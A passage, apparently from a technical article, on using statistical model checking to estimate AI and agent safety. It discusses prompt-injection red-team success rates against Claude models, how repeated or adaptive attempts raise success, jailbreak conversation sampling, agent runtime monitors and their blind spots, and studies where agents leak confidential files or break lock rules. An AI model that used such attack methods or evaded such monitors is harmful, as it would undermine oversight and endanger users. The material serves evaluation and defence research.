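Both tests used the same models and scenarios and differed only in the attacker. The attack success rate against Claude Opus 5 was 2.68% with the earlier attacker and 90.93% with the stronger one. Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker but much less safe against the stronger one. A company that compared the two models using only the first test would have been wrong about which was safer against the stronger attacker.

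Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test. Real attackers usually can't practise on the exact scenario, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. With safeguards switched on, the stronger attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 fell to 12.80% of attempts, although it still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. But Shade did not train against the newest models, so an attacker who could practise on them might do better. In strategy sampling terms, these figures are lower bounds on what the best attacker could do in those scenarios.

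The system under test also included more than one model. When a safety classifier blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, may answer instead. All the stronger attacker's successes against Fable 5.1 came from requests that the older model answered. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. That doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the blocked requests, because the classifier determined which requests reached it.

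Fixed tests also become less useful as models improve. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the company's latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests, and OpenAI trained an automated attacker to find further weaknesses. Collecting more attacks doesn't necessarily help. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, describes research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain many copies of one attack. Those copies would cover only one of the strategies an attacker could choose.

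### What repeated attempts add up to

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1% after ten attempts, 63% after 1,000 and 95% after 3,000. An attack that almost always fails can therefore be a serious threat to an agent that reads thousands of untrusted messages.

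Anthropic's figures for the fixed attacks partly fit the formula. The system card's breakdown for Fable 5.1 shows five successes in 7,124 runs, or 0.07%. At that rate, the formula predicts 0.7% after ten attempts and 1.05% after fifteen, almost exactly the reported values. But five successes are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If the runs were independent, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the rate would extend from 0.02% to 0.16%, and the chance of a success within 1,000 attempts could be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. For Fable 5, the formula predicts 8.6% after fifteen attempts, but the reported figure is 6.5%.

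The gap is much wider for Shade. If each attempt had an independent 2.68% chance of success, 200 attempts would succeed at least once in 99.6% of scenarios, or practically all 40. The earlier attacker succeeded in 27 against Opus 5. The successes clustered because some scenarios were easy and others nearly impossible.

If successes cluster because some targets are more vulnerable than others, and the attacker learns nothing from failure, repeated attempts at one target are always less likely on average to produce a success than the formula predicts. In the extreme case, one target in a thousand is always vulnerable and the rest never are. A thousand attempts at one random target then have a 0.1% chance of producing a success, the same as a single attempt, but an attacker who tries a thousand unrelated targets once each has a 63% chance of at least one success. An attacker who learns from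 each failure can do better than the formula predicts, whether attacking one target or many, because p rises as the attempts continue.

Repeated attempts also raised the risk for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, according to figures VentureBeat took from its February 2026 system card. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended thinking and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These two rates match 11/14 and 8/14 after rounding, and Anthropic's September test of the same kind used 14 scenarios. If the February test did too, the 95% interval for 11 successes in 14 runs from about 49% to 95%, and further attempts at the same scenarios would hardly narrow it.

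Statistical model checking can handle an adaptive attacker if the tester makes the attacker part of the system. One run is then a campaign of, say, 200 attempts by a particular automated attacker, and the property is "at least one attempt succeeds". The attacker may learn during the campaign, since its program determines the probability of each choice. The campaigns must be independent of each other, so each one starts with a fresh copy of the attacker and a newly drawn scenario. The result is a sound interval for that attacker's probability of success and a lower bound for the best attacker's.

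An upper bound has to cover attacks that nobody has tried. A certificate based on randomly drawn conversations doesn't provide one, because an attacker isn't limited to typical conversations. Designers can instead restrict what the agent can do. If a separate program refuses every message to an address outside the organisation, attackers can't use that route, whatever text they write, and ordinary model checking can examine the program for every possible input.

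## What has the method found about systems with neural networks inside?

A trained neural network can choose the actions in a Markov decision process, just as a fixed attack strategy does. The network takes the current state and returns an action, which turns the process into a Markov chain that the tester can sample. *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2022) named this combination of neural networks and statistical model checking. The tester only needs to be able to run the network, not to understand its weights.

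### A network that drives

The test case, Racetrack, began as a pencil-and-paper game. A car crosses a grid from a start line to a goal line and must not hit a wall. At each step, the driver changes the horizontal and vertical speeds by −1, 0 or 1, which gives nine possible actions. An action fails with probability 20%, as if the road were slippery, and the car then keeps its old speed. If the car is at (4, 7) with speed (2, 0) and the network picks (−1, +1), the car lands on (5, 8) with probability 80% and on (6, 7) with probability 20%.

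The network is small, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. Its input is 15 numbers describing the car's position, its speed and its distances from the walls and the goal. Gros and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 20 to 50 for crashing. They chose these values because training worked with them. With harsher penalties, the car learned to stand still or drive in circles, and with milder ones it learned to crash quickly. A high reward is therefore a poor guide to safety, so they checked two properties directly: "the car eventually crashes" and "the car reaches the goal without crashing first".

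The statistical model checker MODES estimated each property separately for every square of the map, with the car starting there at rest. For each square, it made enough runs for a precision of 0.01 at 95% confidence, with at most 10,000 steps per run. Only the action failures were random, so each estimate applies to one trained network on one map, from one starting square and at one probability of action failure.

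The 95% confidence level also applies to each square separately. One map has 990 squares, including walls, so up to about 50 of its estimates could be off by more than 0.01. This matters little here because the faults the method found were much larger.

On the smallest map, the probability of a crash was mostly below 0.1, but on the other two it was above 0.5 from many starting squares. Some of the faults could not be seen in the usual record of training, which shows only the average reward. Between 70,000 and 90,000 training episodes, the average reward rose slightly, but the chance of reaching the goal from one area near the start fell below 0.25. On a ring-shaped map, a network that always trained from the start line happened to find the goal by the bottom route first and never learned to drive the top half.

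Gros and colleagues also tested a network on a road where actions failed 50% of the time instead of 20%. They used an exhaustive model checker to compute the best result any driver could achieve on that road, and the network matched it only near the goal. This comparison separates the network's mistakes from crashes that no driver could avoid.

The number of runs needed depended mainly on how good the network was and barely grew with the size of the map, even when the model had almost 150 million states. A few runs are enough for bad networks, which nearly always crash, and for good ones, which nearly always arrive, but middling networks need many more. The tests of larger maps still took 158,377 hours of processing.

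The main restriction is that the tester needs an executable formal model of the task, as *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) points out. Racetrack's rules fit in a short file, but a real road with other drivers is much harder to model. Racetrack's network also receives the car's exact position. If it worked from camera images, the tester would need a way to turn every state of the model into a picture.

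### Simulators instead of formal models

Most researchers who train such agents have a simulator but no formal model. Many simulators share a programming interface called Gymnasium. Its `reset` function starts a new run, and its `step` function carries out an action and returns the agent's next observation, the reward and whether the run is over. In *PyDSMC*, Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues present a tool that needs only these two functions.

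The user writes each property as a function that takes a finished run and returns a number, such as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The user also states whether the number is a yes-or-no verdict, a quantity with known limits or a quantity without limits, and sets either a precision or a maximum number of runs. The tool then picks a statistical method, makes the runs and reports an interval. Its default methods are standard but unsound. Users can ask for sound ones, such as the Clopper-Pearson interval for verdicts, but none is available for quantities without limits.

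The PyDSMC paper uses the tool to check how researchers usually report performance. Many papers show only a training curve, which plots the average reward against training time. These averages include rewards from random actions the agent takes to learn, and the network keeps changing over the period being averaged. The paper therefore pauses training at regular points to test the network in separate runs without the random actions. Most of the time, the training curve lay outside the 95% interval from these runs.

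The two curves also peaked at different times, and a researcher who kept the network from the training curve's peak would have had one much worse than the best available. The team found only a few tasks where the training curve was a good guide, and had to look for them. The highest score among many evaluations is also partly luck, so the final figure should come from fresh runs.

In a second experiment, the team evaluated one trained agent on each of eight standard tasks, with between about 2,000 and 249,000 runs per task. The agent stayed fixed while the simulator supplied the randomness, such as starting positions and moving obstacles, so each confidence interval applies only to the agent and simulator tested. In one task, an agent had to cross a grid without hitting three moving obstacles. Its average discounted reward was only 0.14 out of a possible 1, and the other properties were needed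 to explain why. The agent reached the goal in 49% of runs and practically never collided, but the average run lasted 112 of the 144 steps allowed because the agent often stood still until time ran out.

Two tasks show how an interval can lose its guarantee. In a task where a car must climb a hill, the agent always reached the top, and the default interval for the probability of success was the single point 1. The tool treated this property as settled after the first 1,000 runs, although a sound interval would still have extended down to 0.996. In a driving task, the paper gives the possible range of the total reward as −100 to 150, but the average was 209. The rewards it lists can add up to 250, so the upper limit is probably a mistake. If the tool was given the same limit, the "sound" interval for that task was not sound, because the method relies on the range that the user enters.

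### One language model among 320 agents

No formal model exists for most of what a language model does. Some researchers learn Markov chains from agents' logs, while others run the whole system many times. Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026) took the second approach in *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, using Schelling's model of segregation, a classic social simulation. About 320 agents from two groups live on a 20 × 20 grid. An agent is happy if at least 70% of its neighbours belong to its own group. Otherwise it moves to a random empty square.

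In the modified version, one agent used a language model to classify its neighbours. Each neighbour supplied either the sentence "Sky is beautiful" or "Fire is beautiful". The prompt gave the model a preference for either blue or red, and the model had to make one tool call per neighbour to count that neighbour as similar or different. Everything else followed the original rules.

The researchers first tried four sizes of the open model Qwen3.5 on simple classification tasks. The two smallest made mistakes or got stuck, while the two larger ones passed every check. The hardest check, with three neighbours at once, gave each model only six attempts. Even if the attempts were independent, six successes would be compatible with an error rate of up to 39%. An agent in the simulation can also have eight neighbours, rather than three.

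The full experiment used the second-largest model, with 4 billion parameters. The statistical model checker MultiVeStA estimated the average fraction of happy agents at each of 60 steps, with 95% intervals at most 0.1 wide. The starting layout and the moves were random, while the model and its prompt stayed fixed. The researchers also kept the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words, at zero to make the answers as repeatable as possible. Each version needed only 20 runs. The original took about 2 seconds in total, while the version with the language model took 8,917 seconds (nearly two and a half hours) because each run made 61 calls to the model, at about 7.3 seconds per call.

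Blando and colleagues conclude that the language model didn't change the simulation's behaviour, because the two curves looked the same and statistical tests found no significant difference at any step. But the experiment was unlikely to detect a difference, because only one of the 320 agents used the language model. Even if that agent and all eight of its neighbours became unhappy, the fraction would change by less than 0.03, well within an interval 0.1 wide. The 20 runs were enough to estimate the agents' average behaviour, but not the language model's effect on it. The same runs contained about 1,220 classifications, each with a known right answer. Counting the errors among them would have tested the model much more directly, without any more runs.

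### Conversations drawn at random

A chatbot's failures depend on what people ask it, so a tester has to decide where the questions come from. In *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) present C3LLM, a framework that draws whole conversations at random and bounds the probability that a model gives a catastrophic answer in such a conversation.

The researchers started from 68 harmful requests in a public test set, 28 about chemical or biological weapons and 40 about cybercrime. For each request, three language models wrote less obviously harmful questions on related people and books, and the researchers kept 100 of them. They then built a graph for each request, linking any two questions that were similar in meaning but not near-duplicates. A conversation consists of five questions from this graph. No question may repeat, so the state of the random process includes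 the questions already used as well as the current one.

They used four ways of drawing the questions:

- **Random questions.** Every unused question is equally likely to come next. Each has a 20% chance of getting a jailbreak prompt in front of it, a text designed to stop the model from refusing.
- **A path.** Each question is linked in the graph to the one before.
- **A path to a risky question.** The path must end at a question close to the harmful request.
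- **An adaptive path.** If the model answers, the next question is likely to be closer to the harmful request. If it refuses, the next question is likely to be further away.

They sampled 50 conversations for each combination of request and way of drawing questions, and had another model, GPT-4o, judge whether any answer revealed the harmful information. From the results, they computed a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for each combination. The table gives the median lower and upper bounds across the 40 cybercrime requests for two of the four ways of drawing questions.

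| Model | Random questions | Path to a risky question |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0.000 to 0.071 | 0.001 to 0.106 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.028 to 0.205 | 0.195 to 0.467 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.086 to 0.314 | 0.309 to 0.597 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.374 to 0.663 | 0.432 to 0.718 |
| Mistral Large | 0.652 to 0.892 | 0.533 to 0.805 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.721 to 0.935 | 0.543 to 0.813 |

The highest figure, a lower bound of just over 70% for DeepSeek-R1, corresponds to 42 or 43 catastrophic conversations out of 50. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and their makers have since released newer ones.

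Each certificate gives a 95% confidence interval for the probability that GPT-4o judges at least one of the model's answers catastrophic in a five-question conversation about one harmful request. The conversation is drawn by one of the four methods from one set of 100 questions. The certificate applies only to one version of the model with one set of settings, and the measured probability includes the effect of any mistakes GPT-4o makes as a judge.

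Changing how questions are drawn can greatly change the result. For Claude Sonnet 4, the median interval rose from 0.028–0.205 with random questions to 0.195–0.467 with paths to a risky question. For DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral Large, random questions with jailbreaks were more dangerous than paths to a risky question. Wang and colleagues also found, for a single request, that longer conversations raised the risk for three of the five models tested, while using 50 or 150 questions instead of 100 made little difference.

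A lower bound of 0.4 means that at least 40% of the possible question sequences can lead to a catastrophe, as the paper suggests, only if every sequence is equally likely. On a path through the graph, some sequences are much more likely than others, so a few common ones could account for most of the risk. The 95% guarantee applies to each request's interval, not to the medians in the table, and about two in 40 intervals could miss the true value.

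Wang and colleagues compared the certificates with two simpler tests that used the same questions. One asked each question on its own, and the other asked them in fixed conversations of five questions. Each model had 160 certificates, one for each combination of 40 cybercrime requests and four ways of drawing questions. For DeepSeek-R1, the certificate's lower bound exceeded the failure rate for single questions by more than 0.05 in 157 cases, but exceeded the rate for fixed conversations by that margin in only 22. For gpt-oss-120b, the numbers were 110 and 2.

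Conversations have a higher failure rate than single questions partly because each one gives the model five chances to fail. If each question had an independent 10% chance of a catastrophic answer, 41% of conversations would contain one. The comparison with fixed conversations is strict because it uses the lower end of an interval, which with 50 runs can be 0.15 below the observed rate. Still, it suggests that the fixed conversations had already revealed much of the risk. The benefit of random sampling is that the result applies to a defined set of conversations.

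The interval also combines two kinds of chance, the choice of questions and the model's choice of words. A failure rate of 10% could mean that every question leads to a failure one time in ten, or that one question in ten always does. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, isolate the second kind by fixing the prompt and sampling only the model's answers, so each bound covers one prompt at one temperature. In their example, the model gave no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0, so their 99% Clopper-Pearson interval for the lower temperature starts at zero.

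### Pass, fail or inconclusive

Companies that run AI agents often need to know whether a new prompt or model has made an agent worse. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) gives the example of a customer support agent that sends 93% of requests to the right department on Monday but only 71% on Wednesday, after the provider has updated the model. A single test run would probably pass on both days.

AgentAssay repeats a test many times and computes a Wilson interval for the pass rate. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the required rate, and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the verdict is "inconclusive" and the tester needs more runs. According to Bhardwaj, if the required rate is 85% and the agent passes 90% of its runs, the verdict is inconclusive after 50 runs and after 100, and a pass after 200.

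The last verdict depends on the choice of interval. After 180 passes in 200 runs, the Wilson interval starts at 0.851, just above the requirement, but the Clopper-Pearson interval starts at 0.8498, just below it. A tester who wanted a sound interval would have to do more runs. Bhardwaj uses the Clopper-Pearson interval to prove that false passes are rare, but the tool mainly uses the Wilson interval.

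Each test fixes the input, the prompt, the tools and the model, and the randomness comes from the model's choice of words and anything unpredictable in the tools. The interval covers the agent's pass rate on that one input. An agent that passes a suite of 50 tests has 50 such intervals, which don't show how it would do on a new test.

To find out whether an agent has become worse, the tester compares runs of the old and new versions. Bhardwaj gives a formula for the number of runs needed for a 90% chance of detecting a real decline and a 5% chance of a false alarm. By this formula, detecting a fall from 93% to 71% takes 48 runs of each version, and detecting a fall from 93% to 88% takes 585.

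AgentAssay can also use Wald's sequential test. In Bhardwaj's example, the tester wants to distinguish a 90% pass rate from an 80% one, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a decline. The paper says that a fixed-length test needs about 109 runs, while the sequential test needs an average of 52 if the agent is fine and 34 if it has become worse. The second average is too low. Wald's formulas give an average of about 54 runs in both cases, which is about half as many as the fixed-length test needs.

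In the paper's experiments, sequential testing reduced the number of runs by 78%. A reduction this large is possible when an agent does much better than required. In the example above, an agent that never failed would pass after 20 runs.

Bhardwaj reports even larger gains from two other techniques, but neither measures how often an agent fails after an update. The first turns each run into a "fingerprint", a short list of numbers that describes features such as which tools the agent used, and tests whether the average fingerprint has changed. In the experiments, it detected 86% of changes where pass-or-fail testing detected none. However, an agent can change how it works without failing more often, so a changed fingerprint is only a reason to investigate. The second technique analyses recordings of earlier runs, so it requires no new runs, but recordings made before an update can't show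 how the agent performs after it.

### What a run costs

The Racetrack network took 1 to 4 milliseconds to choose an action, which made it practical to test every square of a map. A call to the language model in the segregation study took about 7.3 seconds, thousands of times as long. A run of that study's simulation took a tenth of a second without the language model and about seven and a half minutes with it.

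Commercial models are usually faster, but each run costs money. The AgentAssay experiments cost $227 for 7,605 runs with five models, or about 3 cents per run. Bhardwaj estimates that a complex task with a leading model costs $5 to $15 per run. The next table applies these figures to three sample sizes from the Okamoto bound. Precision and error probability are both 0.1 for the first and both 0.05 for the second. For the third, precision is 0.01 and error probability is 0.05.

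| System | One run | 150 runs | 738 runs | 18,445 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segregation model, original | 0.1 seconds | 15 seconds | 74 seconds | 31 minutes |
| Segregation model, one language model | 7.4 minutes | 19 hours | 3.8 days | 95 days |
| AgentAssay experiments | $0.03 | $4.50 | $22 | $550 |
| Complex task, leading model | $5 to $15 | $750 to $2,250 | $3,700 to $11,000 | $92,000 to $277,000 |

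Using more computers shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the bill. Each row also covers only one estimate. A suite of 50 tests with 100 runs each would cost $25,000 to $75,000 at Bhardwaj's prices, every time the company changed the agent. Adding language models to a simulation also multiplies the running time. If all 320 agents in the segregation model had used a language model, with calls made one at a time, the 20 runs would have taken about a month.

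These costs help explain why the samples are so small. Wang and colleagues used only 50 conversations per interval, but with 68 requests and four ways of drawing questions, this came to 13,600 conversations and 68,000 answers for each model. Their intervals are up to 0.29 wide, and halving that width would take about four times as many conversations. Showing that a failure is rare costs even more. Putting a failure rate below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, which at $5 to $15 per run cost $15,000 to $45,000 for a single property. If one run fails, the number needed rises to about 4,700.

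## Can an AI agent's run be described as states and discrete events?

In one sense it clearly can. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and messages and tool calls are also discrete, so the email agent fits Younes and Simmons's definition. A tester who samples whole runs doesn't need a list of states. Difficulties arise when someone wants to calculate with the states, for example to work out the risk of a leak halfway through a run.

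### States that never recur

The email agent's full state has to include everything that can influence its next step. *ExpGuard* (2026), a paper on protecting agents from corrupted memories, also treats any stored experience that an agent has loaded as part of its state. A process whose state is this complete is a Markov chain by construction.

But such a state contains the whole history of the run, which grows with every step, so an email agent never returns to an earlier state the way a queue returns to length 2. Two runs rarely share a state for long either, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² possible texts of five tokens. To estimate what usually follows a state, an analyst has to see that state many times, and here almost every state occurs once.

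The usual remedy is a short list of abstract states, such as "reading mail" or "confidential file open". These recur often, but they omit history that may still affect the agent. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), agents had to respect locks on files while the locks changed. Agents that acted without reasoning first never broke the rule before the first announced change, but then broke it more and more often as the episode went on. The violation rate stayed low for agents that reasoned first. A Markov chain with one state for "about to move a locked file" would assign the same probability of a violation throughout the episode.

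In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) used public logs to measure how much an agent's earlier steps help predict its next one. They reduced each step to its type, such as "search" or "edit", and calculated the uncertainty about the next step's type in bits. For the coding agent SWE-agent, the uncertainty was 2.16 bits with no history, 1.06 given the previous step, 0.80 given the last two and 0.79 given the last three. The previous step reduces the uncertainty most, but the one before it still removes about a quarter of what remains.

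These figures concern the type of the next step, not whether it does harm. A "send email" entry looks the same whether the attachment is a public document or payroll records.

### Movement between events

With robots and vehicles, the state also changes between events. In *Statistical Model Checking for the Analysis of Attacks in Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, Bernardeschi, Fagiolini and colleagues simulated an attack on a platoon of four vehicles driving close together in a line. A remote controller receives each vehicle's position, speed and acceleration over a mobile network and sends acceleration commands to the three followers. The messages are discrete events, but the vehicles keep moving between messages and can collide at any instant.

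The researchers used UPPAAL, which lets a modeller define quantities that change continuously. Position changes at a rate equal to speed, and speed at a rate equal to acceleration. The simulation checks for collisions every 0.01 seconds. Two cars closing at 5 metres per second get only 5 centimetres closer between checks, so the checking interval hardly affects the result.

In the attack, the first follower starts sending false data after 30 seconds. The attacker adds a slow wave to the reported acceleration and alters the reported speed and position to match, which makes the false data hard to detect. (The paper gives the frequency as 1 Hz, but its formula produces one cycle every ten seconds.) At an amplitude of −0.08, the false position also drifts by about 0.13 metres per second, so after about a minute and a half the drift equals the intended 11-metre gap. The controller keeps closing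 a gap that doesn't exist, and the follower hits the leader. At +0.08, the follower drops back and there is no crash.

Driving patterns and network delays varied at random. For a range of amplitudes, Bernardeschi and colleagues estimated the probability that a gap would be more than 15% off target within ten seconds of the attack's start. Very small amplitudes had no effect on safety.

Sampling works here because the simulator tracks the true positions at every moment. A log of the messages alone would not be enough, since the attacked car's messages are false.

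Software agents have a milder form of the problem. A colleague might change a folder's permissions while the model is writing an email. A tester who inspects the folder only after the agent's own tool calls could miss the change, so changes made by others need to count as events too.

### From logs to a Markov chain

*ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) describes a monitor that uses abstract states to predict danger. In the paper's running example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on.

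An expert first writes yes-or-no questions about the situation, such as whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for ten minutes. The answers together define the abstract state, so three questions give at most eight states. The expert also rules out impossible states and transitions.

The program then counts transitions in logged runs and estimates the probability of moving from state i to state j as

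(nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ),

where nᵢⱼ is the number of observed moves from i to j, nᵢ is the number of all moves out of i, and kᵢ is the number of states that can follow i. The added 1 is called smoothing. If the agent left a state 30 times and never made one of three permitted moves, that move gets a probability of 1/33, or 3%. Smoothing avoids treating an unseen move as impossible, but the 3% comes from the formula and not from the logs.

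PRISM uses this chain to compute, for each state, the probability that the agent will stay safe from then on. If the probability falls below a chosen threshold, the monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

With enough logged runs, Wang and Wei can also guarantee the computed probability to a precision ε with error probability δ. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the household tasks would need 530 to about 100,000 runs. The driving scenarios would need 185 to 1,016 for a weaker guarantee. The experiments used 30 runs per task or scenario, so the guarantee doesn't cover their results. Wang and Wei say they wanted to test whether the monitor was useful with little data. The guarantee also assumes that the abstract states form a Markov chain, an assumption they list as a main threat to validity.

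The household agent used the language model GPT-4o-mini.

| Response to predicted danger | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | none | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

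Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold prevented most unsafe runs, but about 87% of runs then ended with neither an unsafe event nor a completed task. Warning the agent instead allowed nearly as many completed tasks as stopping it at a threshold of 0.3, with half as many unsafe runs. However, the probabilities were computed from logs of agents without a monitor. They may not apply to an agent that has just read a warning, because it may behave differently.

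Wang and Wei also tested the monitor on Apollo, a driving system with no language model. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms and gave a warning before the violation in all seven scenarios, but the warning time ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds. At 0.7, the longest warning time was 38.66 seconds, but the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe drive, so its alarms could not be used to tell safe drives from unsafe ones.

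Some traffic rules have deadlines, such as moving off within ten seconds of a green light. For these, Wang and Wei add a countdown to the state. This puts the relevant part of the history, when the light changed, into the chain's current state.

Much of ProbGuard's success may depend on the expert's questions. Cho and colleagues rebuilt it for five sets of agent logs that had no such questions, so they used the type of each step as the state. They measured how often a randomly chosen failed run got a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, where guessing would give 0.5. ProbGuard scored between 0.53 and 0.72, even with the best of 20 settings for each set. Their own method, which also uses details such as message lengths and error rates, scored between 0.70 and 0.94. However, they were comparing their own tool with a rival, and the labels recorded task failures rather than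 safety violations.

In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies and found that runtime monitoring is the most mature way to enforce safety rules on agents, but that its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons.

### Updating the model as the agent works

ProbGuard's chain stays fixed once the monitor is in use. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) proposes updating the model while the agent runs, which could help if the agent's behaviour changes. The program records each tool call as a move between states and revises its estimates. The model checker Storm then recomputes quantities such as the probability of success and the expected number of remaining steps, and the program can raise an alert if one crosses a limit.

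The example is RepairAgent, which fixes software bugs. Its states include "understand the bug", "collect information" and "try to fix the bug". After forming a hypothesis, the agent searches the code 75% of the time and looks for similar function calls 25% of the time.

AgentGuard builds a Markov decision process, which leaves the choice of tool open. The maximum probability of success that Storm computes therefore applies to an agent that always chooses the best tool. Suppose searching the code leads to a fix 40% of the time and looking for similar calls 60%. The maximum is 60%, but an agent that chose each tool as often as RepairAgent does would succeed only 45% of the time. Koohestani uses the maximum to predict how likely a fix is, but a Markov chain with the observed tool frequencies would suit that purpose better.

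AgentGuard is a proof of concept. Developers have to define its states by hand, and the paper doesn't report how accurate its predictions are.

### Two situations in one state

Correct frequencies can still give a wrong estimate of risk. Suppose a company has logs of 1,000 runs of its email agent. The agent opened a confidential file in 100 runs and only public files in the other 900, and in every run it then wrote to a customer. It leaked the confidential file in 20 of the 100 runs. An analyst uses a single state, *writing*, whether or not the agent has opened the confidential file.

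| Transition | Runs | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Start → confidential file open | 100 of 1,000 | 10% |
| Start → public file open | 900 of 1,000 | 90% |
| Confidential file open → writing | 100 of 100 | 100% |
| Public file open → writing | 900 of 900 | 100% |
| Writing → leaked | 20 of 1,000 | 2% |
| Writing → finished | 980 of 1,000 | 98% |

Even if all these estimates are exactly right, the chain gives a leak risk of 100% × 2% = 2% when the agent opens a confidential file, but the true risk is 20%. A monitor that intervenes when the computed risk exceeds 5% would miss every leak. After the agent opens a public file, the computed risk is also 2%, although the true risk is zero.

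The error is easy to overlook because the chain correctly gives a 2% risk at the start of a run. But suppose the company asks what would happen if it blocked access to confidential files. The analyst sets the probability of the first transition to zero, and the chain still predicts leaks in 2% of runs.

Splitting *writing* into two states, according to whether the agent has opened a confidential file, corrects all these answers. But each extra yes-or-no fact can double the number of states. Twenty such facts can produce over a million states, which leaves fewer observations of each in the same logs.

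Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) had a similar problem with real model output in *SafetyDrift*. They logged 357 runs of a Claude Sonnet-based agent on 40 simulated tasks. Each state recorded the most sensitive data the agent had accessed, the most powerful tool it had used and whether its actions were reversible. They grouped the 60 combinations into five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated".

With all the tasks pooled, an agent at the "mild" level had a 46% chance of a violation within five steps, compared with 30% for one at the "critical" level. Mild had the higher risk partly because mild states came disproportionately from research and communication tasks, which all ended in a violation. With a separate chain for each type of task, the risk from "mild" was 85% in research and communication but below 5% in system administration and debugging.

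The pooled chain also implies that every agent eventually commits a violation, although only 3% of the debugging runs contained one. The chain has no state for a finished task, so the agents it models never stop working.

### Testing the Markov assumption on logs

An analyst can check whether the current state is enough by fitting a second model in which the next state depends on the last two. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) compares the two models with the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters:

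ΔAIC = −2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) + 2(k₂ − k₁).

ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the logarithms of the probabilities that the one-state and two-state models give to the logs, and k₁ and k₂ are the models' numbers of free parameters. A negative ΔAIC favours the model with the longer memory. In the email example, including the previous state raises the log-probability from −98 to −50 and adds one parameter. ΔAIC is then −94, so the analyst should reject the merged state.

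The paper adds a second check, which compares the number of steps in successful runs with the number the chain predicts. This check would find nothing wrong in the email example, because all the runs have the same length. It also missed the problem in all 15 sets of artificial logs that the researchers generated with a longer memory, which the first check caught every time. The combined test accepted all 30 sets that came from a true Markov chain. These tests used only artificial logs, so they don't show how often real agents would pass.

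A chi-squared test on Dhodapkar and Pishori's logs rejected the assumption that the next risk level depends only on the current one. Knowing the last two levels instead of one raised the accuracy of predicting the next from 75.3% to 81.6%. But a monitor that used the last two levels performed no better than one that used only the current level. Both caught 36 of 38 violating runs and raised false alarms on 4 of 34 safe ones. A chain that fails the test can therefore still be useful for raising alarms, but that usefulness is not enough to justify reporting its output as the probability of a violation.

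Passing the test is weak evidence when there are few logs. With six working states plus success and failure, the two-state model has about 210 more parameters, so it must raise the log-probability by more than 210 to be selected. With few logs, it may not reach that threshold even if the agent does have a longer memory.

The comparison also uses only one extra step of history. If the email agent always looked up the customer's address before writing, the last two states would be the same in every run and the test would find no difference. The analyst would need to suspect the cause and compare the leak rates directly, which are 20 in 100 runs with a confidential file and none in 900 without. It also helps to compare the predicted risk in each state with what happens in fresh runs, but this too can miss differences between runs that share a state.

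### Exact checks on a smaller problem

Another option is to avoid logs and compute exact probabilities for a restricted version of the model. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) does this for short pieces of text. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The tool keeps the likeliest tokens until their probabilities add up to a limit α or it has kept k of them. It puts the rest into one dead-end state, then repeats the process for each text it has kept. The model checker Storm then computes the probability of the property on the resulting tree.

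Given the opening words "Lolita, light of my life," the model Gemma-7B had a 33% chance of producing a five-token continuation very close to the novel's text. The smaller Gemma-2B had a 6% chance.

Each state is a complete text, so the tool doesn't merge different histories, but the tree grows quickly. For five tokens from Mistral-7B, with α = 0.8 and k = 15, the tree had about 255,000 states and took 13 hours to build and check.

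The tool keeps the tree finite by limiting text length and discarding unlikely tokens. With α = 0.8, each step can lose up to a fifth of the remaining probability, or more if the limit k applies first. After five steps, the tree may cover only 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the total probability. In a test with ten tokens and α = 0.6, the coverage could be as low as 0.6%. The probability that a certain kind of word appears is then exact for the tree but only a lower bound for the language model. Sampling 18,445 five-token continuations would estimate the model's probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, and take only about 92,000 token choices.

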